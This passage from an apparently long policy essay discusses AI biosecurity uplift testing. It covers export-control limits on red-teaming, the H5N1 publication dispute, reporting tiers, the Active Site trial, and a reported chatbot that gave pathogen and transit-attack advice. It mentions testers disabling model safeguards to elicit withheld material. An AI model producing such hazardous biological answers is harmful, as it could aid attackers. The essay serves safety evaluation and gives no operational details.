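The Commerce Department's rules allow many transfers without a licence to people from the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which works to limit the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's rules have no such exception for biological agents. Both departments can approve repeated transfers to named people for several years, so a company that plans ahead can avoid some of the delay.

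Neither set of rules covers information that is already public, but confidential test results generally don't count as public. A model may also combine public facts into something new. The results a company has most reason to keep secret are therefore the hardest to share with a foreign expert who could interpret them.

Another Commerce Department rule forbids Americans, wherever they are, to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not apply to someone who tests a model to prevent misuse, but the department had not confirmed this. They cite no case of a government punishing a tester, so the main effects are probably delay and excessive caution. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls hindered safety testing and asked for a general authorisation.

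Bloomfield and colleagues propose clear guidance and a narrow exemption for approved organisations, which would have to screen staff, keep records and accept audits. They also see some value in the existing rules, which give developers a good reason to test models before release. If a released model gave controlled information to a foreign user, its developer might be responsible for an illegal export.

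Outside researchers may face legal action from the companies whose models they test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies promise legal protection to people who test their models in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. Such a promise could stop a company from suing a tester but could not protect the tester from criminal or export law.

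### Risks created by the test itself

A trial can teach its participants skills that they could later misuse. This risk is greatest when the trial finds a large uplift from AI, because many people in the AI group have then become more capable. The extra risk is small for ordinary laboratory techniques, such as those Active Site's participants practised, which American universities already teach to far more students every year. A trial that took people closer to making a dangerous agent would be harder to defend on these grounds.

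Planning trials teach less technique, but they ask people to think like attackers. OpenAI limited what participants could learn from its GPT-4 trial by using a different biological agent for each stage. Researchers could also vet participants for violent or extremist views, which would be sensible for sensitive tasks but would make the participants even less like the people the trial is meant to represent.

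Participants need protection too. In a wet-lab trial, beginners act on advice that may be wrong. Staff can't correct ordinary mistakes without distorting the results, but they must step in if a mistake could hurt someone, so the trial needs safety rules that override its scientific design. Consent also matters in written trials. Before they start, participants should know that they will leave behind a document describing how to kill people, and who will be able to link it to their names.

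Tests also create dangerous text. When researchers turn off a model's safeguards, they produce the material the safeguards are meant to withhold, and the best plan from a planning trial may be more useful to an attacker than any single chatbot answer. Deleting these records after grading would be safest, but then nobody could check the grades or learn more from the records later. The reanalysis of Active Site's cloning task, for example, depended on saved chat logs and notebooks.

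Question sets need protection because a developer could use the questions and answers to train a model, which would spoil the test and might make the model more dangerous. In its published principles, SecureBio says it withholds the answers to its private tests, reports only summary results, and forbids companies to train on any part of the tests. It may also refuse to run a test if the protections against misuse are inadequate.

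### Publishing results and the H5N1 precedent

Biosecurity researchers call the risk from spreading true information an information hazard. The best-known dispute over one began in 2011, after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made viruses based on H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers usually use ferrets as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to find out whether it could cause a pandemic and to help countries recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared that someone could use the papers as instructions for causing a pandemic.

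In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of two flu papers, one by Fouchier and one by Kawaoka, without the details that others would need to repeat the work. Flu researchers paused such experiments the next month. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured eventual publication in full, partly because nobody had a practical way to give the missing details only to people with a legitimate need. The US board then considered revised papers and changed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*. Both papers were published by June.

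The dispute is a useful precedent because the reviewers saw the papers after the viruses had been made, when the only choice left was how much to print. Researchers planning an uplift trial can decide what they will publish, and arrange who will receive the details they leave out, before they recruit anyone. The 12–6 vote suggests that they shouldn't expect experts to agree on what is too dangerous to publish.

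Uplift trials are easier to publish safely than the H5N1 work, whose methods were central to its scientific value. Researchers can usually publish a trial's success rates, which don't reveal how to make a virus, and withhold the sensitive tasks, rubrics and transcripts. But even a success rate can guide an attacker if it shows that a particular model is good at a particular stage, especially if anyone can download that model.

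In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* set out who should see what:

| Who should see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, type of test, participants' backgrounds, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as governments, other developers and selected researchers | Detailed methods, full descriptions of the threat and detailed analysis |
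| Only those who need it to protect the model | Specific weaknesses, training data and private question sets |

A worrying result can move information into a more restricted group. The brief also reports that some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This is a good principle because such a claim helps the company release its model, which gives outsiders more reason to check it, and because the test should have produced less material that is dangerous to share.

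### How Active Site handled these problems

Active Site addressed most of these risks before its laboratory trial began. The proxy tasks were harmless even in combination. Participants worked at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels and the standard one for handling human cells. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that everyone completed online and in-person safety training first. This training did not teach them the tasks, and they received no other laboratory instruction.

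Participants gave written consent, and the researchers told them they could leave and still be paid for the time they had spent. The bonus for finishing was a reasonable way to limit dropouts, but it also gave anyone who felt uncomfortable a reason to stay. The published entry requirements included age, availability, English and laboratory experience but not motives or criminal history, which seems reasonable for tasks this harmless.

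An independent ethics board, Advarra, approved the protocol and every change to it. Boards like this mainly protect participants. Under the US federal rules that most of them follow, they should not count the possible long-term effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board could therefore approve a trial that was safe for its participants even if publishing it would help an attacker.

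Active Site had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board advised on the study design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. This was better than the H5N1 process in one respect, because the people who authorised publication could also raise objections before the work began.

Two of the trial's funders each had a seat on the board, which is a weakness. One was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the three companies whose models Active Site tested. The funders had no authority over the design, and nothing suggests they tried to influence the decision to publish. Still, a board that can block publication for safety reasons could also block an embarrassing result, and outsiders might not be able to tell which had happened. Future trials could avoid this by keeping funders off the board, or at least out of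 the vote on publication.

The trial also shows that using a harmless task can let researchers publish their methods. The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends keeping detailed methods for uplift studies private or within trusted networks. Active Site was still able to publish its pass marks, the materials it supplied and its rules for each group, because none of this described how to make a weapon.

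### What the precautions cost

Each precaution makes the result harder to apply to a real attack. A harmless virus may be easier or harder for a beginner to produce than a dangerous one. Testing tasks separately removes the risk that a small flaw in one stage will ruin a later one. Active Site also simplified some of the work, particularly joining DNA. Active Site warns that the results do not show whether participants could complete a whole project by themselves.

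These changes bias the result in different directions. Simplified tasks probably raise the success rates of both groups, but they lower the measured uplift if they remove problems that a chatbot would have solved. The real effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the trial's estimate.

Secrecy also makes it harder for other safety researchers to measure risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a study of risks across many models, had neither comprehensive uplift studies nor access to more hazardous private question sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test. It had to rely on other benchmarks, though it acknowledged that earlier models had done well on a benchmark without giving people significant uplift.

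Confidential tests by experts are even harder to assess. In 2026, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman described his test of a chatbot to the New York Times. According to a summary by the news site SFist, the chatbot explained how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and identified a weakness in a major transit system. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," Relman said. The chatbot's developer later added safeguards, but he considered them inadequate.

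Relman's reaction deserves to be taken seriously because he knows enough to recognise dangerous advice. But the summary omits the company's name, the pathogen and how much he could have found without the chatbot. Without the transcript, other experts can't judge whether the advice would have worked. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm, but outsiders can't check that claim either.

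A company could settle the disagreement better by giving the transcript to several independent experts than by publishing it. The experts would also receive the best material that another specialist could find online in the same amount of time, and they could then publish their verdict without the details. This would be weaker than a controlled trial, but it would give the public better evidence than one expert's alarm and a company's denial.

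### How much secrecy is justified?

The best argument for secrecy is that researchers can release withheld information later, but nobody can recall a dangerous method once it has spread. Attackers may also learn from details that look harmless separately, so whoever decides what to publish can easily underestimate the risk. And knowing that experts are worried about a method may draw attackers to it.

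But secrecy can also keep information from people who would use it to reduce the risk. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of experts' views on information hazards in biosecurity, one expert describes struggling even to define the problem when entering the field, because people were unwilling to explain it. The expert thinks this leads people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and discourages others from joining the field. It also makes outsiders doubt that the danger exists. Uplift research has a similar problem, because readers are asked to accept burdensome restrictions based on evidence they can't see.

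The arguments for openness and secrecy are both persuasive, but they apply to different information. Testers should publish sample sizes, margins of error and pass marks, but keep transcripts secret. Private rubrics, like those for Anthropic's planning trials, fall somewhere in between.

Deciding these intermediate cases requires agreed rules and a reliable way to share information with selected people. Diggans, a speaker at a workshop described by the National Academies, called for more formal norms on what counts as a significant information hazard. *BioTIER* finds little guidance on giving verified researchers controlled access to models, because most policies assume access is either public or private. Without such arrangements, researchers face the same choice as the H5N1 reviewers, who could either publish the details for everyone or withhold them from nearly everyone.

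### Who should run the tests?

AI companies can test a model without its safeguards before anyone else has it, and act on the results immediately. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all expanding their work on biological risk testing. But companies also gain from reassuring results. Independent testers have a smaller conflict of interest, though they depend on companies for access and often for money.

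Governments are better placed to run the most sensitive tests because they can compare results with classified intelligence about real attackers and already have rules for handling dangerous information. Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute has run wet-lab tests and internal studies with beginners. But government work can be the most secretive, and Project Bacchus shows that other countries may suspect a realistic defensive test of being offensive work.

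The UK announced another possible tester, the AI Biosecurity Lab, in October 2026. Its initial priorities are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government's description, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. The description doesn't mention uplift trials. The Hindustan Times went beyond it by listing the prevention of AI-assisted weapons among the lab's aims. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* notes that details of the lab's remit had yet to emerge.

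The lab will be an independent non-profit. OpenAI and Anthropic will together contribute computing and model credits, access to their models and technical support. Credits don't pay for laboratories or participants, so this support would not by itself fund a wet-lab trial. It would also give the lab a reason to stay on good terms with both companies, which would matter if it ever published a damaging result about one of their models.

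The AI Security Institute seems better suited than the new lab to run uplift trials. It already tests advanced models and received another £120 million in the same announcement. The new lab could help by developing harmless proxy tasks or providing laboratory staff. It would then not have to judge the models of companies whose credits it relies on.

### Tests that may not be worth running

A test is hard to justify if no possible result would change anyone's decision. If a company has already decided to apply its strongest protections, another attempt to extract a complete attack plan may produce little besides dangerous text. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises the US government's AI testing centre to start with the outcomes it most wants to prevent, then identify the abilities that could lead to them, and only then create tests. It warns against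 tests that lack rigour or address lesser risks. Following this advice would save money and reduce the amount of hazardous material testers produce.

Tests of novel weapons have the worst balance of risk and benefit. If a model proposes a new pathogen and experts confirm that it would probably work, the test has created a serious information hazard. If the experts can't tell, the testers have learned very little. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, some testers reduce the risk by asking models to redesign harmless organisms instead. These tasks still have the usual problem with proxies, but it is probably worth accepting for novel threats.

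The main objection to this caution is that attackers don't need permission to experiment. If developers avoid a test because the answer might be dangerous, a malicious user could find that answer first. This argument is most convincing when a company is about to release open weights, which it can't recall, but it doesn't justify every test. A wet-lab trial with a harmless virus can show how much a model helps beginners without creating a new weapon, whereas asking the model to invent a weapon could create the danger that the testers were trying to measure.
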